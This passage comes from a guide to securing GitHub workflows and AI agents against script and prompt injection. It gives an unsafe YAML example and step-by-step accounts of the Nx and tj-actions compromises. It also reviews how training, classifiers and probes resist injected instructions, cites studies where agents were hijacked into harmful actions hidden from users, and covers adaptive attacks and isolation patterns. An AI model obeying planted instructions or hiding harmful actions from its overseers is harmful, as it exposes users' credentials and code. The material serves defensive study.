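A maintainer could accept everything so far and still want an agent. Rules fail honest users every day, while attacks are rare. Agents also handle situations nobody planned for, and building a proper workflow takes time that small projects don't have. Current models refuse many injections, and platforms can now confine agents whose models don't.

GitHub's *Agent of the Day* (2026) argues that one of the company's own labelling agents is flexible and "isn't just running a fixed script". Its evidence is that, on a busy day in May, the agent took 28 turns over ten minutes, four times as many as in an earlier run, and gave a reason for each label. But a script can also handle a longer queue by calling a model once for each issue. Both issues the agent labelled in that run were automated reports, and it labelled them "automation". The program that created them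 could probably have added that label itself. GitHub's current documentation, *Safe Outputs*, describes a setting for this.

The engineering effort is a more serious objection. *Engineering Robustness into Personal Agents with the AI Workflow Store* (2026) suggests that building a secure and reliable workflow may take far more time and resources than letting an agent improvise, and proposes reusing workflows to spread that effort. That is a hypothesis, and the evidence from smaller jobs is more encouraging. Microsoft's team spent about as long on its divided pipeline as on the prototype that failed. Reuse also spreads flaws, as happened when projects copied GitHub's summary template.

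Better models make successful attacks less frequent but don't change what an agent can reach. *SoK: PIAtlas* (2026) reports that injections refined against a particular model still often succeed with recent models such as GPT-6 Sol.

The best argument for keeping an agent is that it can be confined. Under GitHub's current system, the agent has no secrets and can't write to the repository. It submits requests, and a separate job with its own permissions checks them and carries them out. An agent that may request only labels from a list, for one issue, can change no more than the keyword rules can. This is a good answer to the objection that agents are too dangerous, but it works by limiting the agent to a short list of actions, as the simpler designs already did. It also depends on more parts, including a container, a firewall and a proxy for the model's credentials, and a mistake in any of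 them could let the agent do more.

Using an agent to choose labels adds risk and upkeep without an obvious benefit over a single model call. An agent is more useful for finding the cause of a bug, which requires searching the code, running programs and following up on the results. GitHub acknowledges that such work needs wide access to compilers, scripts and the repository, which makes the agent harder to confine. A project may reasonably accept that risk for debugging and still leave the labels, the version check and the reminder comment to scripts.

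## Writing scripted steps without injection flaws

A script that adds labels or requests a missing version number has no model for a stranger to persuade, but it still processes the stranger's text. *A Retrospective Survey of 2024/2025 Open Source Supply Chain Compromises* lists 18 break-ins and examines how each attacker first got in. Five began with a GitHub workflow that an outsider could start, and none of those attackers had to persuade a model. Such workflows tie with phishing as the most common confirmed cause.

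### How a title becomes code

Workflow files use expressions, written between `${{` and `}}`, to insert values such as an issue's title. If a shell script contains an expression, GitHub replaces it with the value before the shell runs the script. The shell then processes the stranger's text as part of the maintainer's script, a flaw called script injection.

Suppose a workflow prints the title of each new issue. Here are three ways to write the step:

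```yaml
# Unsafe: GitHub pastes the title into the script
- run: echo "Received ${{ github.event.issue.title }}"

# Still unsafe: the second expression pastes it too
- env:
    TITLE: ${{ github.event.issue.title }}
  run: echo "Received ${{ env.TITLE }}"

# Safe: the shell reads the variable as the script runs
- env:
    TITLE: ${{ github.event.issue.title }}
  run: echo "Received $TITLE"
```

Suppose someone files a report titled Crash when I open "Settings". In the unsafe versions, the first quotation mark in the title ends the text the maintainer meant to print. The log shows the title without its quotation marks, which looks like a cosmetic bug. A title with only one double quotation mark, such as one about a 13" screen, stops the script with an error. An attacker can use the same flaw to add a command. Deleting quotation marks from titles wouldn't prevent this, because the shell also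 runs commands written in certain notations inside double quotes.

The second version is easy to mistake for the third, and GitHub's *Expression injection in Actions* includes the same mistake as a warning. In the third version, `$TITLE` is the shell's own syntax. The shell parses the script before replacing the variable's name with the title as text, much as a database handles a parameterised query. The quotation marks around `$TITLE` are still necessary because without them the shell splits the title into separate words and may replace an asterisk with a list of files.

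The fix works only if nothing later parses the title as code. A script that passes the title to a second shell as part of a command reintroduces the problem. Switching languages doesn't help by itself, since an expression pasted into JavaScript can also become code (GitHub, 2023). Datadog's *The case for GitHub Actions security after recent supply chain attacks* (2026) suggests a JavaScript action that receives the title as an input, which works because the code then handles the title as a string.

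### Running a contributor's code with the project's privileges

GitHub offers the pull_request_target event for jobs that need the project's token and secrets even when a pull request comes from a fork. These jobs normally check out the project's code, not the contributor's.

The risk arises when a maintainer fetches the contribution anyway to test it. The contributor can edit the tests and build scripts, so running them gives the contributor's code access to the workflow's credentials. GitHub (2026) calls this a "pwn request".

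In June 2026 GitHub released version 7 of actions/checkout, the standard action for fetching code. It stops with an error if a pull_request_target workflow tries to fetch a fork's proposed changes in one of the common ways. GitHub planned to add the same check to older supported versions in July. The check doesn't cover scripts that fetch the code with Git, or workflows that start when someone posts a comment. An attacker had already used a comment-triggered workflow to steal a token that gave access to Rspack, a JavaScript build tool.

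In November, Gooding (2026) reported a broader restriction in *GitHub to Block pull_request_target Workflows by Default Starting December 2*. Maintainers can override a default, so reviewers still need to look for the `pull_request_target` trigger.

Datadog considers it reasonable for jobs that handle only metadata, such as labels, but the survey of compromises calls it "unsafe at any speed" and says never to use it. The Nx attack supports the stricter view, at least for teams that write their steps in shell, because the exploited workflow handled only a title.

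GitHub recommends running the contributor's code in an unprivileged workflow and using a second workflow, with more access, to act on the results. The second workflow must treat those results as untrusted input, because the contributor's code produced them.

### The Nx compromise

Nx is a build tool with about 6 million weekly installs. According to Socket, its maintainers added a workflow on 21 August 2025 that checked pull request titles. One line used an expression inside a shell command to print the title to the log. The workflow ran on pull_request_target.

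The official advisory, reproduced in Fluid Attacks' *GHSA-cxm3-wv7p-598c nx*, explains why the team underestimated the flaw. After a report, they understood that a title could run code and quickly removed the workflow from the main branch. But they didn't see how an attacker could get publishing secrets, because the workflow held none.

It did have a GitHub token that could write to the repository. Nx's Strumpflohner explains in *S1ngularity* that GitHub had made read-only tokens the default for new repositories in February 2023 but left existing repositories unchanged. At the time, pull_request_target also took the workflow file from whichever branch the pull request targeted. The Nx team believes the attacker chose an outdated branch that still contained the file.

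With the token, the attacker created a new branch, replaced one of the project's scripts there, and started the publishing workflow on that branch through GitHub's API. The workflow had access to the npm token, which the altered script sent to the attacker. Nx's rules protecting its main branch didn't prevent this because the attacker didn't need to change that branch.

On 26 August, the attacker published eight malicious versions of the main package. The first appeared at 6:32 p.m. Eastern time, and all eight were gone by 10:44 p.m. Malicious versions of two smaller packages stayed up until 6:20 the next morning. The added code searched users' computers for credentials, tried to use local AI tools such as Claude and Gemini, and posted what it found in public repositories under the victims' own accounts. BeyondMachines' *Supply chain attack uses AI tools to compromise Nx developer package*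 reports that the security firm Wiz counted more than 1,000 valid GitHub tokens and about 20,000 leaked files.

Passing the title as a quoted variable would have stopped this attack at the first step. The new check in actions/checkout wouldn't have stopped it, because the attacker's code arrived in the title and the workflow didn't need to fetch any files. With a read-only token, the code in the title would still have run, but the attacker couldn't have used it to create the branch.

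Nx now publishes without a long-lived npm token and requires a person to approve each release. After the attack, GitHub Security Lab still found the vulnerable workflow on two other branches. GitHub removed the risk from copies on non-default branches for all projects on 8 December 2025, when it made `pull_request_target` always use the workflow file from the default branch (GitHub, *Actions pull_request_target and environment branch protections changes*, 2025).

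### Caches shared with release workflows

A workflow with few privileges can still be dangerous if a release workflow reuses its cached files. Exploiting this is called cache poisoning, and it is probably how an attacker got from Cline's issue triage to its publishing tokens. An attacker also used it against the Python package Ultralytics, after getting in through script injection in a pull_request_target workflow.

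Until recently, giving the first workflow a read-only GitHub token didn't prevent this, because GitHub issued a separate token that could write to the cache. GitHub's *Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers* (2026) describes a change made in June. Workflows that someone outside the project can start, and that run in the context of the default branch, can now restore files from the shared cache but can't save any. If one tries to save, the job continues with a warning. The change should block the cache step of the attack on Cline.

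Workflows that start on a schedule or when someone pushes code can still write to the cache, so an attacker who gets code into one of them can poison it. Building releases without a shared cache removes this route and is usually worth the few extra minutes of build time.

### Actions that change after review

Workflows usually refer to a third-party action by a version tag, such as v4. Anyone with write access to the action's repository can move the tag to different code. Every workflow that uses the tag then runs the new code, although nobody has edited the workflow file.

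The action tj-actions/changed-files lists the files changed in a pull request, and more than 23,000 repositories used it. On 14 March 2025 an attacker moved its version tags to a malicious commit. The new code searched the runner's memory for secrets and printed them in the workflow's log, which anyone could read if it was public. Fluid Attacks' *CVE-2025-30066* dates the exposure to 14 and 15 March.

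CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, told users in *Supply Chain Compromise of Third-Party tj-actions/changed-files* (2025) to check every run from 12 March to midday on 15 March and replace any exposed credentials. SecurityWeek reported that only 218 repositories had exposed secrets, so the figure of 23,000 counts the projects at risk.

Unit 42's *GitHub Actions Supply Chain Attack* traced the attack back to a pull request opened three months earlier:

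1. On 6 December 2024 the attacker changed a build file in a pull request to a SpotBugs repository. A pull_request_target workflow ran the file and leaked a maintainer's token.
2. On 11 March 2025 the attacker used that token to give a new account access to another SpotBugs repository. The account pushed a workflow that leaked the token of a second maintainer, who also worked on a project called reviewdog.
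3. The attacker used the second token to move a tag on reviewdog's action-setup for just under two hours.
4. A tj-actions workflow ran action-setup indirectly and leaked a token that could write to changed-files.
5. On 14 March the attacker first used changed-files against a Coinbase project, and less than two hours later moved all the tags. Coinbase said its project suffered no damage.

Developers can protect themselves from moved tags by pinning an action to a commit hash, an identifier computed from the code and its history. Moving a tag doesn't change what the hash refers to. Datadog found that 71% of organisations don't pin any actions this way.

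Even if an action is pinned, any action it refers to by tag can still change. An indirect dependency of this kind exposed tj-actions. In March 2026, GitHub announced a plan to lock indirect dependencies as well.

A reviewer should also check that the commit hash belongs to one of the project's releases. Unit 42 explains that a commit made in a fork can appear under the original project's address.

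A pinned action also doesn't receive security fixes until someone updates the hash. Workflows pinned to an old commit of actions/checkout, for example, won't get GitHub's new check against pwn requests. Dependabot, GitHub's update tool, can propose new hashes. Since July 2026, according to GitHub, it has waited until a release is at least three days old before proposing it, which gives others some time to notice a malicious release.

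Security tools carry the same risk. *Hardening GitHub Actions and CI/CD Against 2026 Supply-Chain Attacks* (Trent, 2026) describes how attackers stole a token through a pull_request_target workflow in the scanner Trivy, then moved most of the version tags on two of Trivy's actions on 19 March 2026. A project that adds a scanner to its workflows should pin the scanner too.

### Parsing errors and persuasion

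Wang and colleagues distinguish script injection from attacks on agent workflows by what the attacker has to control. In script injection, the attacker must supply text that the shell will parse as a command, whereas an attacker using a prompt only has to influence what the model does, and an ordinary sentence may be enough.

Script injection is much easier to repair than prompt injection. A reviewer can find the line in Nx's workflow that printed the title, replace the expression with a quoted variable, and know that the line is safe for any title. A prompt has no equivalent line to fix. A maintainer can rewrite it and test it against many hostile issues, but the next one may still succeed.

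This advantage matters only if someone fixes the flaw. GitHub had published advice on pwn requests more than four years before the Nx attack. In 2026, Datadog, which sells a product that detects such flaws, found that 38% of organisations had at least one workflow that was open to script injection or used a dangerous trigger. Attackers clearly expect to find these flaws. *What the GitHub Actions issue-injection campaign means* (Owen, 2026) describes at least 83 posts to 61 public repositories, most of them made within 43 minutes on 1 September. Each post contained a hidden shell command that could run only if a workflow pasted the text into a script. The security firm Radware found evidence that the commands ran in two cases.

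A script with an unrepaired injection flaw can also be easier to exploit than a model, because the shell runs any valid command an attacker injects, while a model may refuse. For example, Datadog's shell script ran hackerbot-claw's code, but Claude refused both of hackerbot-claw's prompt injections. Replacing a well-confined model with a carelessly written script could therefore make a workflow less safe.

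Quoting variables also doesn't prevent pwn requests, poisoned caches or moved tags. These problems come from decisions about which code and files to trust, and a reviewer can't judge those decisions without understanding what the workflow is for.

### What scanners can find

Scanners can find many of these flaws by reading workflow files. *Unpacking Security Scanners for GitHub Actions Workflows* (2026) compares several free scanners against ten common weaknesses. zizmor has rules for all ten, while actionlint covers only five. actionlint has more rules than zizmor, but 28 of its 36 check whether GitHub can run the file. poutine focuses on the supply chain, including third-party actions, and needs the whole repository.

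A scanner that has a rule for a weakness may still miss some cases. GitHub's scanner, CodeQL, also has rules for script injection, but GitHub lists one of them under its extended sets of checks, so whether a scan includes that rule depends on which set the project runs.

Some of what exposed Nx was outside the file a scanner would normally read. Older branches still had the flaw although the main branch was clean, and a repository setting gave the token write access. Wang and colleagues found that ordinary scanners also miss paths that run through a prompt.

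Some tools prevent mistakes before a workflow runs. GitHub's compiler for agent workflows pins actions to hashes and accepts only expressions from an approved list, according to GitHub's *Security Architecture*. It can also run zizmor, actionlint and poutine if the developer enables them.

### Review checklist

- Search shell commands and inline scripts for expressions that contain outside text, including expressions that read environment variables. Replace them with quoted shell variables.
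- Open a test issue whose title contains quotation marks, a dollar sign and an asterisk. The log should show the title exactly as written.
- List the workflows that outsiders can start. Check that none runs a contributor's code while it has secrets or a token that can write.
- Check the repository's default token permissions as well as those in each workflow file.
- Find out who can start the release workflow and from which branches, and keep shared caches out of it.
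- Pin third-party actions to commit hashes from official releases, and check which other actions they use.
- Run zizmor and poutine, then read by hand any separate scripts and any commands that use a model's output.

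## How far a model's own resistance can be relied on

A quoted shell variable is safe for any title a stranger can write, but no prompt can guarantee that a model will ignore instructions planted in one. Developers have spent years teaching models to ignore such instructions, and by October 2026 OpenAI was reporting that one of its models resisted about 97% of indirect attacks. That rate is good enough for some jobs. To tell which ones, a maintainer needs to know what the tests measured and how many times an attacker can try.

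### Training a model to ignore instructions

*The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI, 2024) describes an early method for training a model to rank instructions by role, with text returned by a tool at the bottom. The model learns to follow lower-ranked instructions that fit the task, such as a user asking a translation assistant for a more formal tone. When a lower-ranked instruction conflicts with a higher-ranked one, it learns to answer as though the lower-ranked one were missing. An instruction on a web page to forward the user's email should then have no effect.

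The model still has to judge whether an instruction conflicts with its task, which is hard when the instruction is in a bug report and the maintainers want the model to follow some of the report's requests.

*SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2024) uses preference training, which shows a model a good and a bad answer to the same prompt. The researchers took ordinary tasks and inserted an unrelated instruction into the data. The good answer, y⁺, does the original task, and the bad answer, y⁻, obeys the inserted instruction. Write x for the whole prompt, π for the model being trained and π₀ for a frozen copy of it from before training. Training then minimises:

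L = −log σ(β [log(π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x)) − log(π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x))])

The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β controls how far the model may drift from the copy. L falls as the good answer becomes more likely and the bad answer less likely, relative to the copy. Nobody has to rank the answers by hand, because the program that inserted the instruction can label which answer obeys it. In the researchers' tests, fewer than 10% of attacks succeeded, even when the attacks were more elaborate than those in training.

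Companies now also use automated attackers to produce training examples. Google DeepMind's *Advancing Gemini's security safeguards* (2025) describes training Gemini on effective injections found by such an attacker. OpenAI trained an attacker model called GPT-Red through self-play, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*.

All this training lowers the chance that an attack succeeds, but it leaves the step's reachable actions as they were.

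### Marking and screening outside text

A developer who can't retrain a model can change what it receives. Microsoft's method, called spotlighting, makes outside text look different from instructions. *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (Hines, Lopez and colleagues, 2024) describes three versions:

- Delimiting puts a marker before and after the outside text. An attacker who knows the marker can write a fake ending, so the program should choose a new one each time.
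- Datamarking puts a special character between all the words, so that even a fragment from the middle of the text carries the mark.
- Encoding converts the text into a form such as base64, which the model has to decode as it reads. Weaker models make mistakes with this.

In Microsoft's experiments, marking passages as data cut attack success from over 50% to under 2%. These marks are more conspicuous than an ordinary role label, but the model still has to act on them. As with ASIDE's rotated embeddings, it may recognise a passage as data and still follow the instructions in it.

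A classifier is a separate, usually smaller model that reads outside text first and scores how much it resembles an attack. Ordinary code then blocks anything that scores above a threshold. Microsoft combines spotlighting with a classifier called Prompt Shields, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*.

A classifier's threshold for flagging issues is hard to set because attacks are rare. Suppose a project receives 10,000 issues, ten of them malicious, and its classifier catches 90% of attacks while wrongly flagging 1% of honest reports. It will flag nine attacks and about 100 honest reports, and miss one attack. If the workflow rejects everything flagged, most of the issues it rejects will be honest. The share of honest reports wrongly flagged would probably be higher in projects that discuss prompt injection in their own issues.

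In *LlamaFirewall* (2025), Meta tested a classifier together with a second model that audits the agent's reasoning. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking and travel tasks, the pair reduced attack success from 17.6% to 1.75%. The share of legitimate tasks the agent completed also fell, from about 48% to 43%.

A probe looks for signs of an attack inside the model. As a model reads, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. In *Get my drift?* (2024), Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues recorded these before and after a model read an outside document. Calling the two lists h₀ and h₁, a simple probe computes:

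score = σ(w · (h₁ − h₀) + b)

Training sets the weights w and the constant b so that the score is high when the document has changed the model's task. The researchers found that the score separated clean documents from injected ones almost perfectly, even for kinds of attack that were not in the training data. Running a probe takes little extra compute, since the model has already computed the activations. But the probe needs access to those activations, so a maintainer who calls a model through a company's API depends on the company to run one.

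Developers often combine a model's own resistance with a classifier that detects injections. If the model obeys 3% of injections and the classifier misses 10%, multiplying the two rates gives an estimated success rate of 0.3%. That estimate is right only if the two defences fail independently, and an attacker will look for wording that gets past both.

### What the 2026 scores show

AI companies publish safety test results in documents called system cards. Claude Opus 5, from July 2026, is probably the first example someone would cite to argue that prompt injection is close to solved. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded in Anthropic's 129 browser scenarios. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, called it Anthropic's "least prompt injectable model yet" (quoted in Willison, 2026). ClawSouls' *The most exciting line was buried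 in a system card* quotes him as adding that attack success falls to about zero when Anthropic combines the model's training with probes and Claude Code's Auto Mode.

Other results from 2026 are also good. Digital Applied (2026) reports that adaptive attacks in coding had a success rate of 0.41% against Claude Fable 5, compared with 2.09% against Opus 4.8. Cross (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol scored 97.13% on defense against indirect injection and 99.99% on resistance to direct attacks. The evidence on Google's Gemini 4 is less direct. PromptArmor advertises its *FrontierBreach* as the only known benchmark with successful attacks on Gemini 4 Carbon. PromptArmor sells security products and is promoting its benchmark, but the claim also implies that the model is hard to attack.

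The table converts resistance scores into attack success rates.

| Model | Test | Attack success | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding, 200 attempts, no safeguards | 0% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, 1 attempt, no safeguards | 17.8% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, 200 attempts, no safeguards | 78.6% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, 200 attempts, with safeguards | 57.1% | VentureBeat |
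| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan benchmark, 15 attempts | 5.5% | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan benchmark, 15 attempts | 2.0% | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 5 | Browser, 129 scenarios | 0% | The Decoder |
| Claude Fable 5 | Coding, adaptive attacks, 200 attempts per scenario | 0.41% | Digital Applied |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Indirect attacks in OpenAI's tests, share of attempts | 3.77% | TechRepublic |
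| GPT-6 Sol | Indirect attacks in OpenAI's tests | 2.87% | Cross |
| GPT-6 Sol | Direct attacks in OpenAI's tests | 0.01% | Cross |

Anthropic and OpenAI have both released newer models since these tests, so current rates may well be lower.

The setting can affect resistance to prompt injection more than the model does. In VentureBeat's account of Opus 4.6, attackers never succeeded in a constrained coding environment, but most eventually succeeded when the agent operated a computer through its graphical interface. A maintainer who reads only the coding result will be too optimistic about an agent that also uses a browser.

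VentureBeat, citing the Opus 4.8 system card, reports a 31% hijack rate for Anthropic's browser agent before its safeguards engaged. A developer who calls the model through an API may not get the same safeguards as someone using Anthropic's browser extension. Anyone relying on Opus 5's browser score therefore needs to know which protections were active in the test and whether their own agent has them.

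OpenAI's direct and indirect rates differ by a factor of nearly 300. A plausible explanation is that a user's role is clear from the prompt, whereas tool output mixes useful facts and legitimate requests with planted text. The 99.99% figure is for direct injection, so it is the wrong one to quote for a workflow that reads issues, where the injection is indirect.

The scores also can't be used to rank the companies, because their attacks and tasks differ. Anthropic uses Gray Swan's attacks, an automated attack tool called Shade and its own browser tests, while OpenAI runs its own indirect tests. A 2% rate from one company may therefore represent weaker security than 3% from another.

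If the 129 browser scenarios were a random sample of the attacks a model would face, zero successful attacks would still be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate of up to 2.3%. But attackers don't choose their attacks at random. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) describes a commissioned test of Claude Code that recorded 0.00% attack success, after which a researcher's targeted attack succeeded in roughly 60 to 80% of a small number of tries.

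### Why fixed tests mislead

*The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several universities, tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The defences included marked prompts, specially trained models and classifiers, and most had originally been reported to keep attack success close to zero. When the researchers designed attacks for each defence, success rose above 90% for most of them.

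The attacks used fairly standard methods. In one, a program proposes hostile texts, tries them on the defended model, scores how close each came to working, and produces new versions of the best. It repeats this until one works or it reaches its limit. The researchers also used gradient descent, which uses the model's internal numbers to calculate how to change the text, and reinforcement learning, which trains a second model to attack. People did at least as well. More than 500 entered a prize contest, and together they broke every defence they faced.

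The original tests mostly used fixed lists of attacks written before the defence existed. A classifier trained to recognise familiar phrases can score perfectly on such a list but miss the same requests when they are reworded.

Google had reached a similar conclusion five months earlier. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) tested defences against both fixed and adaptive attacks. Methods such as spotlighting looked promising at first but became much less effective once an automated attacker could adapt to them. The Hacker News (2025) reports that adaptive attacks made the baseline defences ineffective. Google concluded that it needed defences at every layer, from the model down to the hardware that runs it.

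Only the gradient methods need the model's internals, which rules them out against closed models. A stranger on GitHub can use the other methods with just repeated access to a similar system, and a public repository supplies most of what they need to build one. The workflow file shows the prompt, the tools and often the model. An attacker can test on a private copy, as Khan did with Cline's repository, and the maintainers will see only the version that worked.

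Since then, companies have started using adaptive attackers themselves. Anthropic's system cards report attackers' success after repeated attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-Red generates new attacks rather than using a fixed list. Low scores from these tests are better evidence than the ones *The Attacker Moves Second* overturned, but they still cover only the attackers the company tried. OpenAI makes the general point about its alignment tests in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), writing that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

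### What public competitions found

Competitions bring in attackers whom the model's developer didn't choose. The security company Gray Swan ran one from 8 March to 6 April 2025, with the UK AI Security Institute among its sponsors. Participants attacked 22 models acting as agents with simulated tools, either by chatting with them or by planting instructions in data. More than 60,000 of the 1.8 million attempts succeeded, according to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025). For most of the forbidden behaviours, nearly all the agents broke their rules within 10 to 100 attempts.

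Gray Swan's next large contest covered only indirect injection. Dziemian (2026), in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*, reports that 464 people made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 models. The attackers had to make the agent do something harmful and hide it from the user. No model resisted every attack.

The second condition matters to anyone who relies on a person to supervise an agent. A maintainer may investigate if an agent leaks a key and then posts an odd comment, but nobody has a reason to look if the agent leaks the key and still labels the issue correctly.

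The contest covered 41 harmful behaviours by agents that used tools, wrote code or operated a computer. According to *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), the organisers built a benchmark from the results by removing duplicates and taking up to nine successful attacks for each combination of model and behaviour, for a total of 2,679 attacks. Some combinations contributed none because no attack had worked, so even a model that was vulnerable overall could resist every attempt at some behaviours.

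The benchmark is harder than a random sample of attacks because every attack in it worked at least once. But the list is fixed, so its attacks are not adapted to models released later. The organisers also gave the participating companies the full set of attacks on their own models, along with those on open models, to help them improve. A later model may therefore do well partly because its developer has seen similar attacks, and another contest would be a better test.

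A competition can show that a model is vulnerable without showing why, because its attackers change the wording, the hiding place and the goal all at once. *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents* (Salbego, 2026) presents a method from a study of 14 models that combines adaptive attacks with tests that change one variable at a time. For example, if an instruction fails in an issue's title but the same sentence succeeds in a tool result, the tester knows that its position made the difference and can fix that part of the workflow.

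### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

A stranger can usually open more than one issue. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is:

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of succeeding, the chance that 100 attempts all fail is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the attacker has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The attacker needs 69 attempts for a better than even chance.

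| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.87% | 25% | 95% | Nearly 100% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | Nearly 100% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |

The first row treats GPT-6 Sol's indirect rate as a share of attempts. The formula also shows why a published rate needs a clear definition. If Fable 5's 0.41% is the share of individual attempts that succeeded, 200 independent attempts would give an attacker a 56% chance of succeeding at least once. If it is the share of scenarios in which any of the 200 attempts worked, the model is far more secure.

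Real attempts are rarely independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives success rates on a Gray Swan benchmark after one, ten and 100 attempts, which can be compared with the formula:

| Attempts | If independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| 100 | 99% | 63% |

The measured rate rises more slowly, probably because some scenarios are much harder than others. Suppose attacks never work in half the scenarios and work 2% of the time in the rest. The average is 1% per attempt, but after 100 attempts the attacker has succeeded in only 43% of scenarios, compared with 63% if every scenario had the same 1% rate.

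Repeating the same text can also be nearly useless, because a model that always gives the same output for the same input will refuse every copy of an issue if it refused the first.

An attacker can learn from each failure, so the fiftieth attempt may have a much better chance than the first. If the attacker practises on a private copy of the repository, the single issue they open on the real repository may be almost certain to succeed. The average success rate in a system card is then a poor guide to that issue's chance of success, and limiting how many issues an account may open won't help much.

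Attackers also vary in skill. In the contest that Gray Swan ran from 16 to 27 November 2026, 2.8% of 5.7 million attempts succeeded, according to Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. Gray Swan's contests collect jailbreaks as well as prompt injections, so the figure isn't a success rate for injections alone. The 4,508 participants sent an average of about 1,260 messages each. If each message had an independent 2.8% chance of success, almost anyone who sent that many would have succeeded at least once, but only 1,179 people did. Some of the others no doubt gave up early. Even so, the average participant's results are a poor guide to what the best participants can do.

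One attack can also work against many projects, because many repositories copy the same example workflow and use the same model. If each failed independently 1% of the time, one attack on each of 1,000 repositories would compromise about ten. But if an attacker finds a text that reliably works on that workflow, it may work on nearly all 1,000. A low average failure rate then protects each project much less, because the attacker has to find the text only once.

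### When a low rate is enough

Suppose strangers submit 200 hostile issues in a year and the model obeys 2% of them, or four on average. If the model can only choose harmless labels, a maintainer corrects four labels, and the keyword rules would probably have mislabeled more honest reports than that. A better model is worth having because it saves work, but the project would survive a much higher failure rate.

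A low rate of successful attacks can be enough for an agent that drafts replies or suggests changes, if someone reads its output and can reject it. The maintainers should still consider the attacks they won't notice. Dziemian's contest rewarded attackers for hiding what they had done, and a reviewer who has approved 300 good suggestions may not read the next one carefully.

The same four successes would be a disaster if the agent held a token for publishing software. To keep the yearly chance of even one success below 1% over 200 independent attempts, the success rate per attempt would have to be about 0.005%, or one in 20,000. Demonstrating that rate with 95% confidence would take around 60,000 independent trials without one successful attack, and the result would hold only for attacks like those tested. None of the published indirect rates above comes close to that. An agent that reads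 public issues shouldn't have the token, however well the model scores.

Nobody can reliably undo spending money, revealing private data or changing code that other people will run. If the payments are small, a developer can cap the total loss and may then decide that the model's failure rate is acceptable. The damage from a leaked credential is similarly limited only if its permissions are narrow and someone can revoke it quickly.

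## Separating the model that reads from the code that acts

Some jobs need a model to read outside text and a program to take several actions based on it. For example, a release manager might want to find a date on a vendor's page and email it to the team. If one agent does the whole job, the model that reads the page also controls the email tool.

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) describe six defenses in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*. In all six, untrusted text that a model has read must have no way to trigger a harmful action. They doubt that general-purpose agents built on current language models can offer reliable guarantees against prompt injection, so each defense restricts the jobs an agent can do.

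### Choosing from a fixed menu

In the most restrictive pattern, the action selector, a model turns a request into one or more predefined actions and never receives their results. For example, a customer service chatbot could fetch a link to the customer's last order, or open the settings page for passwords or payment details. The issue labeller that picks from a closed list works the same way.

Actions return nothing to the model, so text that an action fetches can't influence it. The request can still influence the model, so every available action has to be safe for a stranger to choose.

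A chatbot also has to write a reply, and a customer could influence that reply through the request. For example, someone might ask for a quote on a car and add an instruction to offer a large discount. In a pattern called context minimisation, the model first turns the message into a database query. The program then deletes the message, so the instruction is gone by the time the model writes the quote.

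### Planning before reading

A menu doesn't help when a later action needs the result of an earlier one. In the plan-then-execute pattern, the model lists its tool calls before it reads any outside text, and the program refuses any call that isn't on the list.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe an assistant that has to send today's schedule to the user's boss. The plan has two calls, one to read the calendar and one to email the boss. Someone who plants an instruction in a calendar invitation can't add a third call or change the email's recipient. But the model writes the email after reading the calendar, so the attacker can change the whole body.

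### Willison's two models

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed splitting the work between two models. The privileged model takes the user's request and chooses the tools. The quarantined model reads outside text and has no tools. An ordinary program, the controller, carries values between them.

Suppose the user asks for a summary of their latest email:

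1. The privileged model asks for the email, and the controller fetches it and stores it as `$VAR1`.
2. The privileged model asks for a summary of `$VAR1`.
3. The controller gives the email to the quarantined model and stores the summary as `$VAR2`.
4. The privileged model tells the controller to show `$VAR2` to the user.

The privileged model sees only the names of the variables. Willison allows an exception when the quarantined model picks from a fixed set of categories, because the controller can check the answer before passing it to the privileged model.

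Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a simpler version for handling many documents, called map-reduce. To collect a month's invoices, the program makes a separate model call for each file, which returns only whether the file is an invoice. A malicious file can be wrongly included in the list, but it can't affect how the program handles the other files.

Willison called his own solution "pretty bad". It makes an assistant harder to build and less pleasant to use, and one mistake that passes outside text to the privileged model removes the protection. A summary can also contain text that tricks the user, for instance into pasting a block of encoded private data into a website.

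Researchers at Google DeepMind later found another weakness. Suppose a user asks the assistant to send Bob a document and says Bob's address is in the meeting notes. The quarantined model has to extract the address, so anyone who can write in the notes can make it return a different one. The privileged model then follows its original plan and sends the document to the attacker.

### One request in CaMeL

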